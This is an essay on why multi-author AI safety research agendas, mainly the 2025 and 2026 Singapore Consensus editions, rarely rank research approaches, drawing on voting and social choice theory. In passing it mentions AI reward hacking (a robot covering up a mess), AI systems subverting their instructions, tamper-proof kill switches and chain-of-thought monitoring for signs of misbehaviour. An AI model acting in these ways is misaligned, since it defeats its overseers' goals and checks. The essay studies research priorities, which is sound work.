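The most surprising omission is model organisms, the deliberately flawed test models that the 2025 edition described as important but underrepresented. The main chapters of the 2026 edition don't discuss them. A funder who started a programme on model organisms because of the 2025 edition couldn't tell from the 2026 one whether the field had grown enough to need no further encouragement or the writers had changed their minds about its importance.

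The 2026 Singapore Consensus names a different topic as neglected. It says the assessment of AI's effects on society is "greatly under-emphasized" in current research, and attributes this to the difficulty of studying effects that are spread out and partly in the future. Like the 2025 version, it doesn't say which research receives too much emphasis.

The 2026 edition also drops explainability, corrigibility (the study of how to make an AI system accept correction or shutdown) and modular systems, though the 2025 edition had noted how little anyone had studied modular systems. Off-switches and procedures for overriding a system no longer appear as research topics in the main report, but a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents still covers them and recommends kill switches that an agent can't tamper with.

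The 2026 edition also drops the suggestion that researchers estimate each promising control strategy's chance of success, which was the closest thing to a call for ranking in the previous edition. Under scalable oversight, it keeps the idea of combining several strategies and estimating their joint chance of success.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus explains why it promoted resilience but not why it dropped anything. The case of model editing suggests that not every removal was based on merit.

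### Agreement on priorities, disagreement on prioritising

The 2026 edition adds a conclusion, which contains the most direct evidence so far about why these documents don't rank approaches. It reports a "high level of agreement among the contributors on priorities", then states among its limitations: "Not all contributors agree on how to best *prioritize* the research objectives outlined ..." (emphasis in original).

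The two statements are compatible if the contributors agreed on which research is worthwhile but disagreed on what should come first. The writers evidently knew of this disagreement, and their listing it as a limitation suggests that they saw an agreed order as desirable.

The admission supports the view that the document lacks a ranking partly because its contributors would have ranked the approaches differently. But it is limited evidence, because "not all" could mean that three people objected or that everybody had a different order. The Singapore Consensus also doesn't say whether the contributors disagreed about the approaches or about the risks. Someone who worries most about child abuse material and someone who worries most about losing control of AI would fund different research even if they agreed on what each approach could achieve.

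Disagreement alone does not prevent a ranking either. A hundred people who each ranked the approaches differently could publish the average ranking and a chart of how much they differed. But the 2026 Singapore Consensus set out to summarise points of agreement, so anything too contentious was likely to be left out. Disagreement and the decision to report only points of agreement together plausibly explain why it has no ranking, though neither would be enough alone.

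However, the doubts about interpretability and the warning about scalable oversight both remained after several rounds of comments from a large and varied group. Evidently, a document with many contributors can still include the claim that an approach may not work, or may even do harm.

### The "everything-bagel" objection

In July 2026 a LessWrong user asked bpomo how much the Singapore priorities captured what bpomo cared about. In reply, bpomo wrote "extremely little" and said the list seemed "public facing and everything-bagel-y", a reference to the bagel with every topping. The commenter, who signed another post on the same page "Ben Pomeranz", described being fairly new to AI safety, knowing very little about the Singapore Consensus and having skimmed its list of priorities by area.

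The reply's first complaint, that the list of most urgent directions includes nearly everything, holds up quite well, since the list draws on 16 of 21 topics. The rest of the document distinguishes between topics more than the list suggests, mostly in the notes on advantages and challenges.

bpomo also complains that most of the seven areas have nothing to do with reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. This depends on what counts. Child safety and mental health clearly don't qualify, and loss of control clearly does. Biological security has a strong claim too, since the 2026 writers think a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible "within months or years", and the work on open-weight models is partly a response to the same danger. The main report also includes research on whether AI could speed up its own development beyond what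 society can manage. The complaint is fair if existential risk means only a takeover by misaligned AI, and overstated otherwise. In either case it is an objection to the document's aims, and a perfectly ranked list of research on consumer protection would not have satisfied bpomo.

The complaint that the proposals are too broad is mostly right. For unlearning, the 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends improving the data, loss functions, optimisation techniques and configurations, which is almost every part of the method. Some proposals are more specific. To track how far AI is automating AI research, it suggests measuring how companies divide research effort between people and AI, how often AI systems subvert their instructions, and whether automated safety work keeps pace with automated work on capabilities. But even these proposals set no target that a funder could use to judge when the research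 had succeeded.

bpomo had proposed an alternative earlier in the thread: an exclusive conference of leading researchers and funders, modelled on the famous list of open mathematical problems that David Hilbert presented in 1900. Participants would argue for the work they favour and describe the outcomes they want in terms that others could verify. They might then bid for each outcome with a share of a large funder's budget, while forecasters estimated what it would cost. Dividing value by cost would produce a ranking by cost-effectiveness. bpomo had low confidence in the details, and acknowledged that such a conference would be hard to structure and might discourage researchers from exploring ideas that nobody had listed.

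The reply attributes the Singapore list's shortcomings mainly to who took part, saying the bar for participation was too low in "seriousness about X-risk and openness/rationality". The 2026 edition can't confirm this because it doesn't report who argued for what. A more modest version of the claim is that people can compare approaches by how well each serves a shared goal, but if their goals differ, they must first agree on how to weigh those goals. bpomo's conference would make ranking easier partly by inviting only people who already agree about what matters most.

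## Do other multi-author documents rank their problems?

Of six other well-known documents that set out problems for researchers in AI safety and governance, only one ranks them, by sorting them into tiers, and it was written by four people. But teams of three and six people published unranked lists, so having many authors can't be the only reason a document doesn't rank its problems.

### Two early lists from small teams

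Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the article that accompanied the 2015 open letter. They sorted the research into short-term and long-term priorities, according to when a problem might arise. Both halves include the same four areas of computer science: verification ("Did I build the system right?"), validity ("Did I build the right system?"), security and control. The long-term half concerns systems that surpass people at most mental tasks. The three authors don't say which half should get more money.

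They defend the long-term half by comparing it to home insurance. Insurance can be worth buying even if a fire is unlikely, and a modest investment in research is likewise justified if there is even a non-negligible chance that AI becomes so capable. This is a good argument for spending something, but it doesn't help a funder decide how much to spend or what to give up for it.

The article also quotes a 2008–09 panel of AI researchers that was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, but agreed that research on understanding and verifying complex systems would be valuable. People who disagree about how likely a danger is can often agree that someone should study it, which is enough to put it on a list. To decide what share of the budget it should get, they would have to return to the question of how likely it is.

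The three authors had input from people at a conference, and thousands of others signed the letter, so the article is only partly the work of a small team. A cleaner case is Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley described five problems, which they illustrated with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (negative side effects).
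- It might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it (reward hacking).
- It might need to know whether an object is rubbish more often than people have time to tell it (scalable oversight).
- It might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop (safe exploration).
- It might use methods in an office that are only safe on a factory floor (distributional shift).

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which has six authors, groups its problems by what goes wrong. The designer may choose the wrong objective, have the right objective but be unable to check it often enough, or have the right objective but a system that learns badly. This grouping doesn't imply that any problem matters more than the others. The paper selects problems that were "ready for experimentation today", which is a test of tractability, but it doesn't compare the problems that passed. It also describes neighbouring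 topics that it leaves out, such as privacy and fairness, as having "both urgency and great promise".

Amodei and colleagues were more critical of possible solutions. One idea for preventing side effects is to penalise a robot for having too much "empowerment", a measure of how much control its actions give it over its future surroundings. But a button that cuts power to a million homes gives a robot only one bit of empowerment, because the robot can only press it or not. The penalty might also lead a robot to break a vase to get rid of the option of breaking it later. They concluded that the idea "would not quite work" as written and suggested research on better variants. The Singapore editions also often treat a method's flaws as a reason for more work on it, but they had a hundred contributors to satisfy, while this paper had six authors.

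The paper's clearest preference is for a style of research. It argues that people can discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions", and that it is usually more productive to study practical problems with modern machine learning. A funder could reasonably take this as a reason to favour experiments over more philosophical work, although the paper doesn't put it in terms of funding.

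### Four authors who graded their problems

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) covers four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and "systemic safety", which means using machine learning to reduce dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks. An appendix divides these areas into twelve problems and rates each problem's importance, neglectedness and tractability from one to three dots.

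A problem gets three dots for importance if progress on it would directly reduce the more plausible risks of a permanent catastrophe. It gets only one for neglectedness if it is among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. It gets three for tractability if a large research effort would be highly fruitful and some easy progress is obviously available. The table groups problems that received the same grades.

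| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection (noticing unusual events or new kinds of misuse) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Machine learning for cybersecurity | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Accurate and honest outputs; finding hidden functions in models; learning human values; stopping models from gaming their objectives | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Turning knowledge of values into action | 2 | 2 | 3 |
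| Coping with rare, extreme events; helping institutions make informed decisions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clarifying values; avoiding unintended consequences | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Adversarial robustness (withstanding deliberate attacks) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The authors did not combine the three grades into one score, and there is no obviously correct way to do so. But we can get a partial ranking without choosing weights. One problem ranks above another if it does at least as well on all three factors and better on at least one. By this test, anomaly detection, cybersecurity or both rank above each of the other ten problems. So one of those two comes first whatever the weights, as long as all three factors count. The choice between them depends on whether importance or neglectedness matters more. At the other end, nine of the eleven other problems rank above adversarial robustness.

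Hendrycks and colleagues thus reached the fourth of the five levels, ordering or tiering. They also meant the three factors they graded to indicate marginal impact, which is what a funder needs to know. Neglectedness roughly accounts for the work that others are already doing.

Their paper also comes close to a negative recommendation. Much of the research on adversarial robustness assumed that an attacker could make only tiny changes to an input, such as altering the pixels in an image. They wrote that researchers "may wish to avoid focusing too heavily" on any one such simplification, and suggested studying more realistic attacks, including ones that people can see and ones that the defender didn't expect. They were gently advising a shift of effort within the field, and didn't say that the field should shrink.

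The authors published the grades despite calling them a rough sketch and giving several sensible warnings about using them. A crowded problem can have neglected parts, as adversarial robustness does. A newcomer may do better on a popular problem with obvious next steps than on a neglected one where nobody knows how to proceed. If everyone followed the table, the neglected problems would soon be crowded.

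The grades have other limitations. The authors did not explain each one, so a reader who disagrees with a grade can't tell where the disagreement lies. The scale for importance puts permanent catastrophes first, which makes the grades less useful to someone who mainly wants to prevent fraud or protect children than to someone who shares that concern. The authors also graded problems, while a funder often has to choose between approaches. For example, the authors expected progress on models that game their objectives to come largely from robustness and monitoring, but a funder can't tell from a high grade for the problem which of those to support.

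Two of the four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, also co-wrote the unranked 2016 list. The change from six authors to four probably doesn't explain why only the 2021 paper has grades. A difference in purpose seems more plausible. The 2016 paper was meant to show that safety research included concrete problems suitable for experiments, while the 2021 appendix was meant to help new researchers find the problems where they could have the most impact.

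### Larger groups and longer lists

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) named 18 challenges and posed more than 200 research questions, each roughly the size of a graduate thesis. The paper has 42 authors, 14 of them marked as major contributors and 16 as advisers. They wrote it mainly for junior researchers and people new to the area, and encouraged these readers to pick the sections that best match their interests.

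The authors explained their selection more fully than the Singapore writers did. They chose challenges that, if left unsolved, would make it very hard to assure the safety of language models, and favoured those that were unambiguous, ready for research, and relevant to the harms of current and forthcoming models. They also named several areas they left out, including cooperative AI and systems that can be proven safe. They attributed these omissions to the paper's focus on language models, so the omissions don't imply a low ranking.

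The authors said they concentrated on challenges that were imminent and "relatively undisputed". This excluded some of the topics that would have been hardest for 42 people to agree on, but people can accept that all 18 challenges are real and still rank them very differently.

Anwar and colleagues also aimed for breadth. They criticised the safety agendas of leading AI companies for concentrating on the directions each company favoured, and offered their own diversity as an advantage. A list does give a newcomer a wider view than a company's agenda would. But when a company puts its own staff on three approaches and leaves out a fourth, readers can learn how it chose to use its resources, which they can't learn from a list of 18.

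The paper describes regulating computing power as possibly one of the most promising ways of governing AI, and says that compliance may be easier to verify than under other methods. But it also lists the relative merits of the different methods, and how to combine them, as a research question. Similarly, the 2025 Singapore Consensus suggests that researchers estimate the chances of success of different control strategies. Both documents leave the comparison that a funder needs to future work. The paper also expresses regret that a lack of academic consensus about risks and remedies left academics "unable to speak with one voice" when advising policymakers.

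*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) was more explicit about not judging the options. Technical AI governance means technical work that helps people govern AI, such as developing ways to verify where a chip is or what data a developer used for training. The paper's 33 authors arranged nearly 40 problem areas in a grid, with six capacities on one side, such as assessing systems or verifying claims about them, and what these apply to on the other, such as data, chips or models.

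The authors wrote the paper partly for research funders, but took no position on whether the governance proposals behind the problems were desirable or effective, or on whether solutions were feasible. A funder would need a view on both questions to rank the problems. The authors had good reason to be careful, because some of the goals conflict. For instance, giving outsiders broad access to a model can make it less secure, and tools that monitor chips to reveal secret AI projects could also help a government spy on people using chips for legitimate purposes.

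Reuel and colleagues matched the problems to readers' skills instead of ranking them. A table lists problems for cryptographers, such as verifying training data, and for hardware engineers, such as making chips resistant to tampering. This may be more useful than a ranking to a researcher who isn't going to change fields, but it doesn't help a funder decide whether to hire a cryptographer or a hardware engineer.

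The paper carries a note that being an author does not imply endorsing all of it, except for the two lead authors. This weakens the case that the paper lacks a ranking because every author would have had to agree on one. The two leads could have added a ranking, or tiers like those of 2021, without committing the other 31 authors to it. Some of the 31 might still have objected to having their names on the paper, but the note should have made a ranking easier to publish than in a document that everyone had to endorse.

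*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) shows disagreement more informatively. One of its entries on safeguards within models covers how to make machine unlearning and similar methods last long enough for people to rely on them. The entry lists who should work on the problem and classifies it as "Lack of Consensus", while the entries next to it concern conflicts with traditional risk management. A funder can see from these labels that experts disagree about a topic, but not how urgent it is.

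In their May 2025 expert survey, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that several overviews of the field made no explicit attempt to rank research directions. They named the papers by Anwar and colleagues and by Reuel and colleagues, the 2025 Singapore Consensus, and the 2025 International AI Safety Report. O'Brien and colleagues had some incentive to stress a gap that their own survey filled, but they seem to be right. They used the list by Anwar and colleagues as a foundation for their survey's 105 topics, so an unranked list can help people who want to make a ranking.

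The International AI Safety Report's lack of a ranking is the least surprising, because the report is a review of evidence. A good review can describe how well monitoring works without advising anyone how much to spend on it.

### Papers about a single subfield

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper with 29 authors, seemed to promise a comparison when it said it would discuss which directions the field "might benefit most from prioritizing". Much of what follows is a detailed criticism of sparse dictionary learning, the most popular method at the time. This method tries to break down a network's internal activity into a very large number of components, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each component will correspond to a concept that people can understand.

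The authors described eight problems with it. In one experiment they cited, researchers replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with a reconstruction made from 16 million such components. The model then did only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computing power, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost much of what mattered. The authors also doubted that rarely active components are necessarily easier to understand. Even with a perfect description of a network's activity, researchers would still have to find the mechanisms that produce it.

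This criticism of a method is more thorough than any in the Singapore editions, and it has 29 authors. They called for better ways to train the dictionaries, new ways to break down networks, and stronger theory, but did not suggest that the field spend less on dictionaries in the meantime. In their conclusion, they also declined to choose between scientific and engineering goals, because they expected the fastest progress from pursuing both, "rather than one at the expense of the other". That may be right, but a laboratory with ten researchers still has to decide how many should work on each.

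Sharkey and colleagues also reported objections to their whole field. They acknowledged that interpretability had produced few tools that made leading AI systems safer in practice, and that its methods did not yet outperform methods that ignore a model's inner workings. Some critics think researchers judge interpretability tools too leniently. The authors replied that these tools could still be useful alongside others, and that further progress might soon improve them. Most of the authors work on interpretability, so they were unlikely to conclude that the field should shrink.

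The interpretability paper does not rank the options within its subfield. Its topic was fixed before its authors started writing, so it doesn't show whether they would put interpretability above monitoring or capability evaluations.

The 41-author position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability also concerns a single approach, reading a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. It warns that this may stop working as developers change how they train models, and recommends investing in it alongside existing safety methods. A large group from competing companies can therefore publicly favour an approach, at least if it doesn't have to say what should get less money.

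### The documents side by side

The table compares the six documents with the two Singapore editions, using the five levels introduced earlier: listing, selecting, stating strengths and weaknesses, ordering or tiering, and allocating effort.

| Document | People named | How they chose topics | Highest level | Negative recommendation | How it shows disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* | 3 authors; over 8,000 signed the letter | Authors, with input from a conference | 3, in places | None found | Reports differing forecasts and a sceptical panel |
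| Amodei and colleagues | 6 authors | Ready for experiments and relevant to leading systems | 3 | None found | Mentions critics of speculative scenarios |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 4 authors | Ready for research | 4 | A mild one, within adversarial robustness | Not shown |
| Anwar and colleagues | 42 authors | Foundational and relatively undisputed | 3 | None found | Describes some debates; leaves out speculative challenges |
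| Reuel and colleagues | 33 authors | A grid, revised with over 30 experts | 3, in places | None found | Only the two leads endorse everything |
| Sharkey and colleagues | 29 authors | Combined views of the authors | 3 | None found | A disclaimer, and a discussion of critics |
| 2025 Singapore Consensus | Over 100 participants | Committee draft, revised after comments | 3, in places | None | No dissent recorded |
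| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Over 100 participants | Committee and lead writers, revised after comments | 3 | None | Admits disagreement about how to prioritise |

Seven of the eight documents stop at the third level, whether they have three authors or more than a hundred. They often describe a method's flaws but rarely state that another method deserves the funding more.

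### What eight documents can show

The 2016 paper has six authors and lists only five problems, but it still doesn't rank them. The need to get many people to sign on therefore can't be the only reason a document leaves its problems unranked.

The number of names may still make a difference. One of the three documents by small teams has tiers, compared with none of the five by larger groups. We would expect this difference if sign-on discouraged ranking, but it is very weak evidence, because if size were irrelevant, the only document with tiers would still have a three in eight chance of coming from a small team. Counting the 2015 article as the work of a large group, because of the conference and the letter, would lower that chance to two in eight.

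The five larger documents also provide less evidence than five documents from separate groups would. Two are editions of the same consensus. Yoshua Bengio sat on the committees for both and is an author of the 2024 papers on language models and on technical governance. Stephen Casper is an author of both those papers and of the one on interpretability. The 2025 Singapore committee also used the International AI Safety Report for its draft, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the Singapore Consensus. Some of these groups may have written lists partly because the documents they read were lists.

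Larger groups also tend to cover more topics, which makes it harder to separate the effect of group size from the effect of scope. Four people can grade twelve problems fairly quickly, but grading more than 200 research questions would take much longer. The number of questions only partly excuses the larger groups, since the 42 people who wrote the 2024 paper could have graded its 18 challenges without grading the individual questions.

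Finally, a collection of open-problems papers is likely to miss many of the people with the strongest preferences, because someone who thinks one approach is much better than the rest has little reason to write a survey of all of them. Anwar and colleagues mention several papers that argue for a single approach. In one of them, Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose turning what AI systems have learned into code that people can formally verify. Tegmark prefers this approach, yet he also helped produce three unranked lists, as a co-author of the 2015 article and the interpretability paper and as a committee member for the 2025 Singapore Consensus.

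## Why might broad sign-on produce a list?

Broad sign-on forces a group to publish a list only if every member can veto a comparison, the members disagree, and they won't publish their disagreement. In other cases it may still make a list more likely, because a large group contains more people who might object to a comparison and more specialists who want their own topic included. But several causes unrelated to sign-on would also produce lists, and later evidence can distinguish between these explanations only if their predictions are clear.

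### A hundred possible objections

Suppose a draft includes the sentence "Unlearning deserves less money than it gets", and each of 100 contributors has a 3% chance of objecting strongly enough to block it. If the objections are independent, the sentence stays in with probability 0.97^100, or about 5%. With only eight contributors, the probability is 0.97^8, or about 78%.

A friendlier sentence, such as "The field needs more research on unlearning", might have only a 0.1% chance of drawing an objection from each person, so it would survive review by the same 100 people about 90% of the time. If the draft starts with 20 sentences of each kind, the group of 100 will end up with about 18 friendly sentences and one critical one. The group of eight will keep nearly all the friendly sentences and about 16 critical ones. The large group's document will look uniformly encouraging, even though about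 97 of its 100 contributors would have tolerated any given criticism.

A ranking is even more vulnerable to vetoes because it makes several disputable claims at once. To rank six approaches, a group has to agree on at least five comparisons between adjacent approaches. If each member has the same independent 3% chance of vetoing each comparison, a group of eight will agree on all five only about 30% of the time, and a team of six about 40%. Vetoes could therefore partly explain why small teams publish lists too, although six people can usually talk through an objection more easily than a hundred can.

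The assumption of independence matters a lot. Suppose that ten of the 100 contributors work on unlearning and each has a 30% chance of blocking the critical sentence, while nobody else minds it. The average risk is still 3% per person. If the ten decide independently, the sentence survives only about 3% of the time, but if either all of them object or none do, it survives 70% of the time. Its survival therefore depends on the number of independent chances to object, which is probably much smaller than the number of names, since people who share an employer or a school of thought tend to object to the same things. For the same reason, the contributors' agreement is weaker evidence than 100 separate judgements would be.

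The voting rule matters even more. Suppose a sentence stays in if two thirds of the contributors approve it. If each of 100 contributors has a 3% chance of objecting, the sentence will almost certainly stay in. It will still stay in about 97% of the time if that chance is 25%, but only about 9% of the time if it is 40%. A two-thirds rule therefore removes sentences that divide the group, while a veto also removes sentences that only one contributor objects to.

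*The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock's economic study of voting rules, gives a second reason why agreement is easier without a veto. In some towns, a landowner can depart from the zoning rules unless 20% of the neighbouring owners protest. If every neighbour had to consent, the most stubborn one could hold out for a large payment. Under the 20% rule, the landowner doesn't need that neighbour's consent, so the neighbour gains little by holding out.

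Buchanan and Tullock also expect agreement to take more effort in larger groups, and in groups whose members differ a lot and know little about one another's wishes. A conference of companies, governments and academics from 13 countries fits that description. However, their case for the effect of size rests on theory and everyday experience with committees, not on measurements.

The Singapore contributors had no known formal veto, so the 5% figure is an extreme case. But both editions aimed to "synthesise points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". If the drafters took this to mean dropping whatever drew a serious complaint, every contributor had something close to a veto in practice.

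### Agreement with gaps in it

If a group ranks A above B only when no member disagrees, the result is usually a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves the others open. The table shows two invented cases in which three groups of equal size each rank three approaches from best to worst.

| Group | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Product safety staff | Monitoring, interpretability, unlearning | Monitoring, interpretability, unlearning |
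| Researchers on AI deception | Interpretability, monitoring, unlearning | Interpretability, unlearning, monitoring |
| Biosecurity researchers | Monitoring, unlearning, interpretability | Unlearning, monitoring, interpretability |

In the first case, all three groups put monitoring above unlearning, so a document that needs everyone's agreement can rank those two. It can't place interpretability, because every comparison involving it has a dissenter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls this method the Pareto dominance procedure, and notes that it never contradicts itself but often leaves options uncompared. The gaps grow quickly with the number of people and topics. The 2025 Singapore edition has at least 57 topics, which make about 1,600 pairs, and one dissenter would be enough to leave any pair unranked.

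Majority voting does better here because it produces a complete ranking. Monitoring beats interpretability by two groups to one, interpretability beats unlearning by two to one, and monitoring beats unlearning unanimously.

In the second case, suppose new evidence shows how easily attackers can fool monitors, and the deception and biosecurity researchers both move unlearning above monitoring. Majorities still prefer monitoring to interpretability and interpretability to unlearning, but a majority now prefers unlearning to monitoring. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each group's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

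In a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If the groups first choose between monitoring and interpretability, monitoring wins and then loses to unlearning. If they first choose between interpretability and unlearning, interpretability wins and then loses to monitoring. The approach that enters last wins, and a contributor who noticed this would have good reason not to sign the result.

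Cycles happen in practice, but they are not the norm. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) cites studies that found them in a 1953 US House of Representatives vote on agricultural spending and in the Swedish and Norwegian parliaments. According to *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86% of a large set of elections had an option that beat every other option head to head, but only 37% of the elections that ranked cities did. The rest had cycles or ties at the top. These figures slightly understate the problem for a group that wants a full ranking, because it also has to avoid cycles further down.

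Discussion may help a group avoid cycles in its majority preferences. Such cycles can't form if everyone places the options along the same line, such as tax rates from low to high, and likes each option less the further it is from their favourite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some experimental evidence that deliberation moves people towards such a shared line. Safety approaches might fit a line from methods that work today to methods that might work on much more capable systems, but they also differ in other ways, such as which dangers they address.

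A group can rule out cycles by requiring larger majorities, but with many options this leads back close to unanimity. *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?* (MacIver, 2017) gives the necessary majority for N options as 1 − 1/N. The majority must actually be larger than that, because the majorities in Condorcet's cycle of three are exactly two thirds. A cycle among N options has at most N links, so if fewer than one person in N rejects each link, at least one person accepts all of them. That person's own ranking would have to be circular, which is impossible. A group of 100 people would therefore need 99 votes on each comparison to be certain of avoiding cycles among 57 topics.

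Ranking is still possible. *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity* (Pongou and Tondji, 2020) shows that smaller majorities can be enough to reach a stable choice if members can amend or withdraw proposals before the final vote, which is somewhat like revising a draft over several rounds. Instead of voting on pairs, a group can also average everyone's scores, which always produces an order.

Averaging has its own drawback. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet five modest-sounding conditions at once. Averaging ranks violates the condition that the order of two options should depend only on how people compare those two. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, one of 15 voters changes where she ranks the other options without changing her mind about X and Z, and this alone lifts X above Z. A disgruntled contributor could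 exploit this, but the flaw seems tolerable in a ranking that is only meant to advise funders.

A group that lets any member block a strict ranking can still call every disputed pair a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) calls the general form of this arrangement a "liberum veto" oligarchy, in which the group never ranks one option above another against the strict preference of any oligarch. In the second case, with all three groups as oligarchs, all three approaches would tie. The result would look just like an unranked list, and readers couldn't tell whether the groups thought the approaches equally good or disagreed completely.

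### Something for everyone

Specialists may also get a long list by supporting one another's topics. In *Simple Majority Voting*, another chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock imagine a township of 100 farmers. Only four or five farmers use each local road, but all 100 pay for its repair. If they vote on each road separately and don't trade votes, a large majority will reject every repair. So each farmer promises to vote for about 50 others' repairs if they vote for his. The township ends up with better roads than the farmers would rationally choose to pay for, because the 49 farmers outside each bargain pay part of its cost.

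This example explains why everyone might get something, but not why a majority doesn't shut out the rest. Many theorists expected legislators to form the smallest coalition that could win, to share the benefits among as few districts as possible. Congress instead tended to form coalitions of nearly everybody. *A rational choice perspective on congressional norms* (Weingast, 1979) argues that this happened because legislators who don't know which majority will win expect to gain more from a norm that includes everyone.

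Suppose 20 specialists are drafting a research agenda. Each gains 10 points if the agenda includes her topic and loses 0.3 points of attention for every other topic. If all 20 topics go in, each specialist gains 10 − (19 × 0.3) = 4.3 points. If a majority of 11 includes only its own topics, each member gains 7 points and everyone else loses 3.3. A specialist with an 11 in 20 chance of being in the majority can expect about 2.4 points, so she should prefer the full list. She should no longer prefer it if each extra topic takes more than about 0.53 points from each of the other specialists, because they then lose more in total than the topic's own specialist gains. An extra topic would take much more from the other specialists in a document with a fixed budget than in one that only gets a page longer.

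Wallis and Weingast (2005), in *Equilibrium Impotence*, used the same reasoning to explain public works in the early United States. Between 1790 and 1860 the federal government spent about $60 million on transport, while state and local governments spent over $450 million. Congress could rarely pay for a large canal, because most districts would have paid taxes for it and got nothing back. But it could pay for collections of lighthouses and harbours spread across the country, which Wallis and Weingast call "something for everyone". They explain this pattern by uncertainty about who would be in the winning majority and by the threat that states would leave the Union if its policies made them worse off.

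Contributors to a research agenda can leave much more easily than states could, by withdrawing their names. Losing one name in a hundred usually matters little, but it might matter a great deal if that person comes from the only Chinese company or the only government institute on the list. In that case, the drafters have a reason to keep the person's topic even if they think it is weak.

It is also hard to compensate researchers for accepting a low rank. *The Rule of Unanimity* explains that, under a unanimity rule, people who would lose from a decision may still agree to it if the winners compensate them. For instance, a factory's neighbours could help pay for equipment that cleans its smoke. People drafting a research agenda have no money to hand out. They can offer a researcher whose field would rank last a longer entry or kinder wording, but that makes the ranking less clear.

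There is no direct evidence of such bargains at Singapore, and they may not have been necessary. Wallis and Weingast assume in their model that a legislator who bears no cost votes yes even if her district gains nothing. If an extra topic has almost no downside for the other contributors, they may accept it without expecting a favour in return, especially if they think it worthwhile. The resulting list would look the same as one produced by bargaining.

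### The price of criticism

A writer risks almost nothing by praising a colleague's field, but criticising it may offend someone who will later review her paper, sit on her grant committee or apply to work with her. If the criticism is right, most of the benefit goes to the field as a whole and very little to her. She might reasonably keep quiet about an approach she thinks is overfunded, even if nobody has a veto and nobody is trading favours.

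Larger groups make this worse because they are more likely to include people who work on any given approach. If 3% of researchers work on an approach, a random group of six has about a 17% chance of including at least one of them, but a group of 100 has about a 95% chance. Those few people may care much more than everyone else about how it is ranked. Buchanan and Tullock stress that an intense minority can defeat a measure that a majority only mildly supports, by offering its votes on other matters. Ninety contributors who would slightly prefer to rank unlearning lower might well give way to ten who have built their careers on it.

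Secrecy should weaken both pressures. Buchanan and Tullock argue that vote trading flourishes when a fairly small number of people vote openly on a series of measures, and that secret ballots hinder it because nobody can check whether the others kept their promises. A secret ballot also protects critics from their colleagues. But an expert who writes alone under her own name lacks this protection, so fear of giving offence could also explain why small teams avoid ranking.

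None of these pressures forces a group to publish a list. Even if every signatory had a veto, 100 people who disagree about monitoring could all sign the sentence "Sixty of us would fund monitoring first", because it only reports how they voted. Large groups in other fields have produced rankings, so sign-on is at most one obstacle among several.

### Explanations that don't depend on sign-on

The simplest rival explanation is that the sponsor never asked for a ranking. The 2025 organisers wanted to "identify and synthesise" priorities, and people who combine several earlier lists will probably write a longer list unless told otherwise. But Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the second Singapore edition, argue for "a shared, prioritised research agenda", which suggests at least some of those involved wanted more than a collection of topics.

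The writers may also have had no fixed budget that forced them to choose among approaches. They were asking for more money for the whole field, so they had good reason not to say which requests a reluctant donor should refuse. This explanation would apply equally to a single author asking for the same money.

Experts may not know enough to rank approaches. No one can say with much confidence, for example, how far another $10 million would advance interpretability. But a group's majority can be right more often than its individual members. Suppose 101 people judge which of two approaches would do more good, and each has a 55% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. That falls to about 62% if they all follow nine opinion leaders, and if they are only guessing, a vote adds nothing. So ignorance would make a large group's ranking worthless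 only if the experts were close to guessing or shared the same mistakes.

Experts may also rank approaches differently because they expect different dangers. Bengio and colleagues came close to testing this explanation when they sorted their advice to policymakers by type of danger. They didn't rank the directions within biological security, although they could have done so without deciding whether biological attacks are worse than loss of control. Disagreement about dangers can therefore explain the lack of an overall ranking better than the lack of rankings within each area.

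Finally, diplomacy needs common ground, and a public argument over which approaches to drop would undermine it. This reason overlaps with the need for sign-on, since a diplomatic document is worth more with more signatures, but eight negotiators from rival governments might feel the same pressure to avoid that argument as 100 contributors. Diplomacy evidently didn't remove all unwelcome judgements, since the 2026 edition warns that open-weight models currently lack effective safeguards against misuse, even though its contributors include staff of Alibaba, which releases such models.

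### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | An observation that would favour it | An observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | Comparisons in early drafts disappear from the version that everyone has to approve | Sharp comparisons survive in documents that everyone approves |
| Only unanimous comparisons count | Experts disagree on most pairs, and the document contains the few comparisons they share | Experts agree privately on an order that the document leaves out |
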